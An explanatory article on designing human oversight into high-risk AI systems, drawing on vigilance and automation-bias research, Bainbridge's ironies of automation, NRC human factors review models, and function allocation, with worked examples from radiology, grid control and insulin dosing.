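# Designing human oversight into high-risk AI systems: interfaces, staffing and training

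## What human oversight is and why it is hard to add late

Human oversight is the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Organisations use it for high-risk AI systems, whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems that look for bleeding in brain scans, dose insulin, help to control air traffic or sift job applications. The overseer is the person who monitors the system, and the operator is the person who carries out the task with it, such as a pilot or a radiologist. Often one person does both jobs. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight for the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

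Human oversight of machines is older than AI. Psychologists have studied people who watch machines in radar stations, cockpits and control rooms since the 1940s. Much of their research has found that people do this badly unless somebody has designed the work, the display and the crew to support them.

### The parts of an oversight arrangement

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework that grew from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity. Somebody has to assign it, train people for it and give them a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to spot an error is not an overseer. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

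Effective oversight can take three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the overseer has to find the wrong outputs among the right ones and decide whether to override them. In what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

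The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing, the people who do it, their tools and their organisation. The overseers receive information from the task layer and can intervene in it. In a repeating cycle, they monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary and then check the effect of the intervention.

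Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool marks suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist reads the marked scan and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

| Step | The radiologist, scan by scan | Senior staff, over weeks or months |
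|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the tool's output with the image | Clinical safety officers follow trends on a dashboard |
| Assess | Judges whether a wrong output endangers this patient | Safety officers look for patterns in the errors and weigh their effect on treatment |
| Decide | Chooses whether to override the output | A governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients |
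| Intervene | Corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

The radiologist both operates and oversees the tool, and has to check it during a busy shift. The radiologist can hardly tell from single scans that the tool has begun to miss more bleeds in one group of patients. The senior staff can protect later patients, but not the one whose scan is on the screen now. Outside the hospital, regulators can order retraining or withdraw the tool's certification.

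Oversight at either speed can fail at five points. First, the relevant information has to be available. A radiologist needs to know if a scan never reached the AI server, because the absence of a flag then means nothing. Second, the overseer has to notice the information, which a crowded screen or a shortage of time can prevent. Third, the overseer has to interpret it correctly, which is difficult if the tool's confidence scores are badly calibrated (a score of 90% should mean that the tool is right nine times in ten). Fourth, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the tool. Fifth, the intervention has to be feasible in the time available and without unacceptable consequences.

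*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar, gives a shorter list of what an effective overseer needs: power over the system, knowledge of the situation and intentions that fit the role. Intentions are easy to overlook, but a hospital that rewards fast reading, for example, gives its radiologists a reason to accept whatever the tool proposes.

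Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to four fields in a paper exercise. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. That is a good reason to use it for planning, but the exercise does not yet show that using the framework reduces harm.

### Limits of the people who watch

**Vigilance** is the ability to stay alert for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on radar. In his laboratory studies, people detected fewer targets as a watch went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that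 urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Seventy-five years later, psychologists still dispute what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell targets from background, offers two candidates, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that targets and non-targets make, divided by the spread of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the watcher reports it. A tired watcher may therefore see less well, or may see as well as before but be more reluctant to report. Watchers may also stop looking for stretches at a time. When researchers reanalysed one large data set that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, using a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead.

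The dispute matters to designers because a clearer display would help a person whose sensitivity has dropped but not one who is looking away. Real oversight is probably harder than the laboratory tasks, because people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer. Some of the classic experiments presented about thirty targets an hour, while the overseer of a good AI system may wait days for a serious error.

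**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two resulting errors, acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the machine did not flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few hospitals would keep a tool that erred in twelve cases out of forty, so these figures are a poor guide to how many mistakes the bias causes in practice,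 but they do show that expertise only partly protects against it.

A course on AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice in those three cases rather than from following the errors.

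**Situation awareness** means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed this three-part model. A 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, cited in slides from the US National Academies, links higher degrees of automation to lower situation awareness, even while the automation is working well. The lower awareness only becomes a problem when the person has to step in.

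**Workload** is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and effort, relative to what they can give. An overseer may have almost nothing to do for hours, then far too much when a fault develops. The number of cases can also surge. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which CT cases during nights, weekends and holidays rose by up to 500%. The AI tool can add to the workload too. In one study included in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read head scans that the software had wrongly flagged.

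### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that ordinary engineering practice makes all of this worse. She was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that tends to include the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

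One of those tasks is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process fades too. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The operator also has to take over when something is wrong and the remedy is unusual, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than normal.

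The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in seconds has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

The operator's other remaining task is monitoring. Nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

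Bainbridge saw a logical problem behind these practical ones. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the person has no clear basis for judging its decisions, which is why Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

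That last step holds only where the overseer has nothing to go on except the machine's output. A radiologist, for example, also has the scan. Tombach and colleagues ran a bleeding detector over 2,960 head scans that radiologists at a Würzburg hospital had already read without it. The software missed 20 of 314 bleeds, most of which the radiologists had found, and it found 12 that they had missed or not documented. Radiologists and software that miss different bleeds can correct each other, provided the radiologists actually read the scans.

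Bainbridge's paper is a short essay that draws on scattered studies and anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. Its best-known conclusion is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene and so get no practice on the job.

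### What AI adds

Many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are old automation problems, as two speakers argued at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, agrees that Bainbridge's warnings about automation still apply, and identifies further difficulties that come from AI itself.

One of these is opacity. Bainbridge recommended that when a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow. Engineers could do that with written rules, but a neural network learns from examples and typically outputs a probability with no readable chain of reasons. An overseer who disagrees with the output therefore cannot trace where the disagreement began.

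AI systems also drift, meaning that their accuracy changes when the patients, scanners or clinical routines change, even if nobody has touched the software. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but drift is hard to notice because each output looks as normal as the one before, and the change may be visible only in results across many cases.

Such systems are also now updated often. Tombach and colleagues compared two prototype versions of the Würzburg software on the same 996 scans. The newer version missed 12 bleeds, compared with 23 for the older one, but it raised 44 false alarms, up from 22. The share of flags that were false rose from about one in five to about one in three. The newer version may well be the better tool, but a radiologist who has spent a year learning how far to trust the flags has to learn it again, and needs someone to point out that they have changed.

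### Changing a finished system

After refinement, the older Würzburg prototype became a commercial product that outputs a single image with the words "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". Suppose a hospital with a similar tool decides its radiologists need a confidence score for each scan. The hospital cannot compute one because it has no access to the model's internals. The manufacturer can, and Siemens Healthineers added a confidence score to the newer prototype.

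Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, worked around this problem at Stanford for another commercial product. They trained five additional models on up to 18,370 labelled scans, ran them alongside the product and used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. In a test on 2,919 scans, all five models agreed with a correct answer from the product in 51% of cases. They also all agreed with a wrong answer in 138 cases, which would have falsely reassured a radiologist. The method is ingenious, but it required five new models and thousands of labelled scans to produce an imperfect substitute for a confidence score that the buyer could have requested in the specification.

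Hardware is even harder to add late. Bainbridge reported a suggestion from the British electricity industry that control rooms should show the main process readings on directly wired displays and leave the quantitative detail to the computer's screens, which may fail in an emergency. Such displays need cables and panel space, so adding them to a control room that is already running a plant costs much more than including them in the original design.

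Staffing becomes hard to change in much the same way. An early estimate of the overseers' workload determines the number of desks, the shift pattern and the payroll. If the estimate is too low, the operator needs more trained people, and changing the software settings won't supply them. A hospital that discovers after buying a system that its one night radiologist cannot check every flag has to find the money for a second radiologist, then recruit one despite a worldwide shortage.

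## Human factors work from first concept to operation

To avoid expensive late changes, designers have to work out what overseers will need before the hardware, contracts and payroll are settled. Human factors engineering, the design of equipment and tasks to fit what people can perceive, decide and do, has methods for this. The most developed process comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Earlier studies had found that poor control rooms, procedures and training contributed to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and elsewhere.

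The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), usually called NUREG-0711, divides the work into twelve elements. NRC staff use it to review applications, and although it is guidance rather than law, applicants tend to organise their work around it. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes the model's logic as top-down. The designer starts with the goals of the plant, derives the functions that achieve them, assigns each function to people or machines, breaks the human share into tasks, and only then designs screens, procedures and training.

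The NRC reviews this process as well as the finished control room. *Human factors engineering program review model*, an early account of the model, explains that the NRC does so because the first applicants for design certification had no detailed design to show, and because many serious human factors problems arise early in design. An applicant can therefore submit its method for an element before doing the work, while it can still easily act on objections.

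### The twelve elements

| Element | What goes in | What comes out | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme management | Design assumptions and constraints | A qualified team, a plan and a log of open issues | Whether anyone can hold back a faulty design |
| 2. Operating experience review | Records of earlier plants, interviews with staff | Known problems and features worth keeping | First division of work, choice of test scenarios |
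| 3. Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | Plant goals, human and machine limits | A list of functions and who or what performs each | Which tasks need analysis |
| 4. Task analysis | Functions given to people | Steps, times, information, controls and skills needed | Staffing, interface, procedures and training |
| 5. Staffing and qualifications | Task times, workload, regulations | Number of people and their qualifications | Control room layout, recruitment |
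| 6. Treatment of important human actions | Risk and accident analyses | The actions that matter most to safety | Where design and testing effort goes |
| 7. Interface design | Task needs, crew size, available sensor data | Displays, alarms and controls | Procedures, training and tests |
| 8. Procedure development | Task analysis, important actions, plant design | Written instructions | What operators learn and rehearse |
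| 9. Training programme development | Tasks, procedures, unfamiliar design features | Courses, simulator exercises, assessments | Whether crews are ready to operate |
| 10. Verification and validation | The complete design, crews, scenarios | Test results and a list of discrepancies | What to correct before start-up |
| 11. Design implementation | The validated design and the plant as built | Evidence that the two match | Whether the test results apply to the real plant |
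| 12. Human performance monitoring | Validation results, training and incident records | Trends and corrective actions | Retraining and later modifications |

Task analysis has the most direct influence on the later design. For each important action, the applicant works out the time available from the way the plant would respond to the fault. It then adds up the time required, including the time to diagnose the fault and choose a response, and adds a margin for error. The action is feasible only if:

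time available ≥ time required + margin

If the sum fails, the applicant has to change something: automate the action, improve the display, add a person or slow the fault down.

Element 6 determines which actions receive this treatment. The NRC treats an action as important if it is identified by either a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each accident sequence is and how much human error contributes to it, or a fixed accident analysis that relies on an operator to act. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* reviews a plant that NuScale Power designed to run twelve reactors from one control room. The risk assessment for that plant identified only two important actions, and the fixed analyses identified none. NuScale included both actions in its staffing plan and simulator tests and gave them their own alarms, displays and controls.

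Results from one element can also change the others. An applicant may start with an older plant's crew size or a target for cutting staff, but the NRC expects it to revise the number as results from the task analysis come in. The NRC also asks applicants to declare any staffing plan or technology they fixed in advance. This practice is useful for AI projects, where teams often budget for one supervisor before anyone has listed what that person has to do.

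Element 10 contains three checks. In the first, the applicant confirms that the interface provides everything identified as necessary in the task analysis, and in the second, that it follows human factors guidelines. In the third, integrated system validation, crews run the whole system through realistic scenarios. A screen can pass the first two checks and still be too hard for a crew to use alongside six others. The NRC still wants applicants to settle matters such as display formats through smaller tests during design, because changes at validation are "much more difficult".

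Accident investigations, research on human performance and accepted engineering practice support the twelve elements. They are good evidence that neglecting human factors contributes to accidents, but weaker evidence that this particular sequence prevents accidents, because plants that follow it also differ from older plants in many other ways.

### What an applicant must submit

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of rules for licensing new kinds of reactor. NRC staff had explained in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) that new rules were necessary because the older ones assumed large water-cooled reactors, and developers of other designs would have needed many exemptions.

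Unlike NUREG-0711, Part 53 is binding. Its section on people is 10 CFR 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. An applicant for an operating licence, or for a combined licence to build and operate, has to provide:

- A concept of operations, which describes who and what will run the plant. It covers the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing and training, normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and modifications, and tests and inspections.
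- A function allocation that assigns each safety function to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics of the reactor.
- Interface features, including a display of the plant's safety status, a warning as it approaches a limit, and direct indication of whether safety equipment is in the right state. Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they are.
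- A staffing plan. Where safety depends on operators, human factors analyses have to support the proposed numbers and qualifications. Every plan must also explain how the shift can reach someone with engineering expertise when it meets a situation outside its procedures and training.
- Training, examination and proficiency programmes, which the NRC approves with the licence.

The applicant must also run a programme for learning from operating experience.

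Several of these requirements would suit AI systems with little change. For example, the interface must automatically show when someone has bypassed a safety system, and a radiologist needs the same kind of warning when a scan never reaches the AI server. The requirement for on-call engineering help would be just as useful to an overseer whose AI system behaves in a way the manual doesn't cover.

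In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green advise developers to define the concept of operations early. They point out that the required human factors work depends heavily on whether operators have to act to control an accident or the plant can do so without them.

### Matching the review to the risk

A small reactor that shuts itself down and cools without help does not need the same scrutiny as one whose crew has ten minutes to start a pump. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore sets out a graded review in five steps:

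1. Characterise the plant. The reviewer collects the concept of operations, the safety analyses, the important human actions and the human factors work done so far.
2. Target the aspects of the design that matter most, judging by their importance to risk and safety and by how uncertain they are. Any request for an exemption is automatically a target.
3. Screen the applicant's human factors work to select the activities that bear on those targets.
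4. Grade the review by choosing the standards that apply to each item.
5. Assemble the plan, with methods, staff and dates.

Suppose a developer proposes that one operator run several reactors from another site. The reviewer might target remote monitoring because there is little experience with it, include the task analysis and staffing tests in the review, and assess the remote displays against a standard from outside the nuclear industry. The reviewer might not separately review a conventional pump control at the same plant.

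This is a large change from earlier practice. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors* that NUREG-0711 structured the review of a large reactor, but reviewers of the new designs can use it as reference material and leave out what does not apply.

Targeted reviews can miss important problems if the reviewer misjudges what matters. The NRC limits this risk by requiring every review for an operating or combined licence to cover the function allocation, the staffing plan and the method for finding important human actions, unless the underlying requirement does not apply. Even if the applicant found no important human actions, the reviewer checks that the method could have found them. An AI regulator could adopt this rule directly. A company that says its system needs no human intervention should have to show how it looked for cases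 that need it.

### Trading crew, skill and equipment

The US armed forces approach the same work from the buyer's side. Human systems integration means treating staffing, skills, training, interface and safety as parts of a system's design, alongside hardware and software. The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction on the subject, DoDI 5000.95, lists seven domains:

- manpower: how many people the system needs
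- personnel: the aptitudes and experience they must have
- training: what they must learn, and how
- human factors engineering: how well equipment and tasks fit them
- safety and occupational health: the risk of accidents and illness
- force protection and survivability: their protection from attack and other threats
- habitability: the conditions in which they live and work

The domains are useful mainly because saving money in one often raises costs in another. A desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks before leave, sickness and training. Removing the desk therefore saves more than four salaries a year for the life of the system, but the remaining crew may need better automation, more experienced recruits, longer training and extra technicians. To weigh this properly, the project team sets the performance it needs and proposes several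 combinations of crew, skill and equipment. It then uses workload models and trials to test whether each crew could cope, and compares lifetime costs only among those that could.

The Department buys the equipment and employs the crew, so it eventually pays for a bad trade-off between the two. A company that sells diagnostic software does not pay for the second radiologist its product makes necessary, so it has less reason to estimate that cost. The hospital has to estimate it before signing the contract.

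Military and space projects rate the maturity of hardware and software on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, from basic principles to proven use. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale of human readiness levels as the standard ANSI/HFES 400. Levels 1 to 3 cover research and the definition of human requirements. By level 4 the team has completed modelling, tests of parts of the task and trade-off studies. Level 6 requires a demonstration of the mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or the real environment. Level 7 requires tests of the actual hardware and software with representative users in the operational environment. At level 9 the system is in successful use, with systematic monitoring of how people and system perform together.

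A gap between a system's technology readiness and human readiness scores is a warning. For example, an AI tool may run reliably on live data in a control centre, which suggests high technology readiness, but if only its developers have used it, its human readiness might be 3. That score is still an expert judgement and can leave out a lot, so a project manager should ask which users, tasks and failures the evidence covers.

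### A worked example

An AI tool for an electricity transmission grid could, for example, recommend switching actions, meaning which circuit breakers to open or close when a line carries too much current. The times below are illustrative.

The concept of operations comes first. It describes how the tool will be used. An operator in a regional control room reviews each recommendation and sends the commands, and the tool cannot switch anything itself. In a storm, several lines may overload at once. If the tool loses its live data, it withdraws its recommendations and the operator returns to existing methods. This fallback already creates a training requirement, because operators have to stay proficient in those methods.

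For the operating experience review, the team interviews operators about their current software. It might learn that the screen sometimes shows a breaker as closed for several minutes after a field crew has opened it. During those minutes, a tool that relies on the same data would recommend actions based on the breaker's old position.

Next, the team defines the function, which is to keep every line within its limits. Following NUREG-0711, it asks what would show that the function is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and ready to stop. Availability is difficult to show here because the tool may be running normally while its data are ten minutes old. The operator therefore needs to see the age of the data as well as a green light showing that the tool is running.

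The team then divides the work. Protective relays disconnect a short circuit in a fraction of a second, far too fast for a person. The tool searches thousands of switching combinations, and the operator decides whether to use the one it proposes. (The next section deals with methods for making this division.)

Task analysis tests whether the operator can do that job. Suppose an overloaded line can carry the extra current safely for 15 minutes. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 2 to understand the recommendation, 4 to simulate its effect on the rest of the grid and 2 to confirm that no repair crew is working on the lines involved. That makes 9 minutes, or 12 with a margin of 3, so the operator can handle one overload in time.

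Two simultaneous overloads take 18 minutes before any margin, so the design fails in the kind of storm for which the utility bought the tool. A second operator would solve the problem. A display that shows the simulated effect next to each recommendation might also solve it, by cutting that check from 4 minutes to 1. Two overloads would then take 12 minutes, and the margin would use up the remaining 3. The simulation has to come from separate software, because the operator loses the independent check if the AI tool produces both the recommendation and the evidence for it.

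The cheapest option is to keep one operator and the original screen. In a storm, the operator would approve recommendations without checking them, and so would provide no real oversight.

Finally, the team identifies the actions on which safety depends, such as refusing a recommendation that would put voltage on a line where people are working. That action needs a clear display, a place in training and its own test scenario. The team should also ask whether an interlock could block the command, so that the repair crew's lives do not depend on one busy person noticing the danger.

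### Where AI development breaks the process

In the nuclear process, designers set goals first and then work out what could achieve them, whereas many AI teams start with a model that can already do something impressive and look for a use for it. The team then tends to define the human's job as whatever the model does badly, which is the leftover allocation that Bainbridge criticised. The team can still write the concept of operations and do the task analysis, but it has to be willing to conclude that the model does not fit the job.

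Bought-in models cause a second problem. The NRC expects an applicant to put human factors requirements into every subcontract that contributes to the human factors programme, and to check periodically that the supplier meets them. This works for a control panel built to order. But the integrator of a general-purpose AI model usually buys one that the provider has already trained for many customers, so the integrator did not specify how the model behaves when data are missing, how it expresses doubt or which mistakes it tends to make.

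The integrator can regain some control by requiring in the contract a fixed version, notice before any change, access for testing and a record of outputs. It can also run the model through its own scenarios and add conventional software that rejects dangerous outputs, such as the interlock in the grid example. None of these measures shows how the model will behave in untested situations. If the provider will not commit to a fixed version, the integrator should not use the model for tasks where a sudden change in behaviour could hurt someone.

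The third problem is retraining. Validation applies to a particular combination of people, procedures and machine. After start-up, the NRC expects licensees to monitor whether the validation's conclusions still hold, but does not expect them to repeat the full validation at intervals. When licensees modify the plant, they update the affected analyses, check whether the important human actions have changed and train the staff before restarting.

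All of that depends on knowing what has changed. This is harder to describe after retraining a model than after replacing a valve, because retraining can change which cases the model gets wrong without changing its specification, screen or manual. Even if average accuracy rises, the errors can move to places where operators have learned not to look. The update to the Würzburg bleeding detector, for example, shifted its errors from missed bleeds towards false alarms.

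A sensible response is to treat each retrained version as a plant modification. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios, including those from the original validation, and compares the type and timing of their errors as well as the totals. If the errors have shifted, crews return to the simulator for the affected tasks. How large a shift should trigger this is a matter of judgement. Frequent retraining makes the trials expensive, which is a good argument for updating a high-risk system less often. A model that learns continuously during operation fits this process worst, because it has no fixed version to validate.

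### Whether early work saves money

Advocates of early human factors work often say that it pays for itself. They are claiming both that late changes cost much more than early ones and that early work finds the problems that would otherwise force late changes.

The best-known figure for the first claim comes from *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), which reports that fixing a software problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, but about five times as much for small, non-critical systems. NASA's *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein and colleagues, 2004) reports that fixing an error once the system was in operation cost from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage.

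A range that wide is of little use for budgeting, and newer data do not always show the effect. Menzies and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects and found no consistent tendency for problems to take longer to fix when teams dealt with them later. Modern tools make many software changes easy, but the finding provides little evidence about control rooms, cables or crews. The projects also came from teams that followed a disciplined development method.

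The most striking figure for the second claim comes from the US Army's Comanche helicopter. Booher and Minninger (2003), in a chapter of the *Handbook of Human Systems Integration*, estimated that about $75 million of human systems integration work avoided some $3.3 billion in costs, a return of roughly 44 to 1. The estimate compares the design with a hypothetical helicopter, and Booher had led the Army's programme. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before production, so most of the projected savings could never occur. The estimate is a reasonable illustration of how much a design team might save, but poor evidence of what a typical project will save.

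A project can make its own estimate instead. If p is the chance that early work finds a problem that would otherwise surface late, L the cost of fixing it late, E the cost of fixing it early and W the cost of the work, the work saves money on average when:

p × (L − E) > W

If a study costs $100,000 and a problem costs $50,000 to fix early but ten times as much to fix late, the study pays for itself when it has more than a 22% chance of finding the problem. If the late fix costs only twice as much as the early one, the study cannot pay for itself through that problem, even if it is certain to find it. The study may still be worth doing to prevent injuries, which the formula leaves out.

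A project with a limited human factors budget should first settle whatever would cost much more to add or change after launch. Rewording an alert may cost little more after launch than before it, but hiring and training a second shift of operators, adding an independent shutdown control or obtaining data that the supplier never agreed to provide can cost far more.

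## Dividing the work between people and machine

Function allocation is the division of work between people, automation and physical safety features. It is one of the hardest decisions to change after launch because it determines what the overseers have to do, and therefore how many are needed and what they must see and know.

### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared human and machine abilities in a report on air traffic control. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) reproduces his comparison. People are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly,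 applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

The obvious way to use the list is to give each function to whichever side does it better. In 1983 the NRC published a procedure for nuclear control rooms based on this idea. The designer first checks whether law, regulation or technical feasibility already determines who or what must perform the function. If not, the designer breaks the function into sensing, thinking and moving, and rates how well people and automation would perform it. If one side would do it well and the other badly, the function goes to the side that would do it well. If both would do it well, the designer prefers the slightly better one, and if both would do it badly, neither should have it.

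Kovesdi and colleagues summarize the main criticisms of the Fitts list. It is old, and machines can do more now than when it was written. It ignores the many ways in which people and automation can share a function. It also does not stop designers from automating whatever they can and leaving people the rest, which was Bainbridge's complaint. Engineers still find it a useful starting point, but a designer of AI systems has to test its claims for each function. For example, the list assigns perceiving patterns to people, yet hospitals buy image-reading software to do this.

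Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a finer division in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
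7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts without involving the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for an overseer because, if a busy overseer does not respond, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

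### Four stages of automation

The ten levels mainly describe how a decision is made and carried out, but a machine can also help earlier. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage can have its own level. For example, a hospital might fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment to a doctor.

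An AI system could help control blood sugar in intensive care, where patients receive insulin through a pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures and brain damage. A nurse would oversee the system, and the designer would have to decide how many stages to automate.

| Last stage automated | What the system does | What the nurse does | Error the nurse must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects glucose readings, feeding records and drug records | Interprets them, chooses a dose and sets the pump | A missing or false reading |
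| Analysing | Also forecasts glucose for the next hour | Compares the forecast with the patient's condition and chooses a dose | A forecast that assumes the patient is still being fed |
| Deciding | Also recommends a dose | Approves or changes it | A plausible but wrong dose |
| Acting | Also changes the pump's setting | Watches, and stops the pump if necessary | A wrong dose that is already flowing |

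In the first two rows, the nurse has to think about the patient to choose a dose. In the third, the nurse can approve a dose without thinking about the patient, and automation bias becomes a serious danger. In the fourth, the nurse has no regular task that requires attention to the insulin, and an error starts to harm the patient before anyone sees it.

The designer can require approval for some actions and not others. Too much insulin usually does harm faster than too little, so the system could be free to reduce the dose but need a nurse's approval to increase it. The nurse would have fewer changes to approve, and a patient whose blood sugar was falling would not have to wait for approval.

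### What more automation gains and loses

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which appeared online a year earlier, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated later stages, or if it did more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

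τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If performance rises with every increase in automation, τ is +1. If it falls every time, τ is −1. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
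| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and make it somewhat less demanding, but people coped worse when the automation broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The workload result is the least consistent, since more automation made people feel busier in two experiments.

The loss was greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, which in the insulin example is the move from the forecast to the recommended dose. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, probably because people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and they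 came from overlapping teams, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the theory on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

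Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But they point out that in the simulator a plant valve failed, while the automation, a computerised procedure system, kept working. Automation that helps crews handle faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve. They also object that the awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were, that eight crews per condition may have been too few, and that the crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

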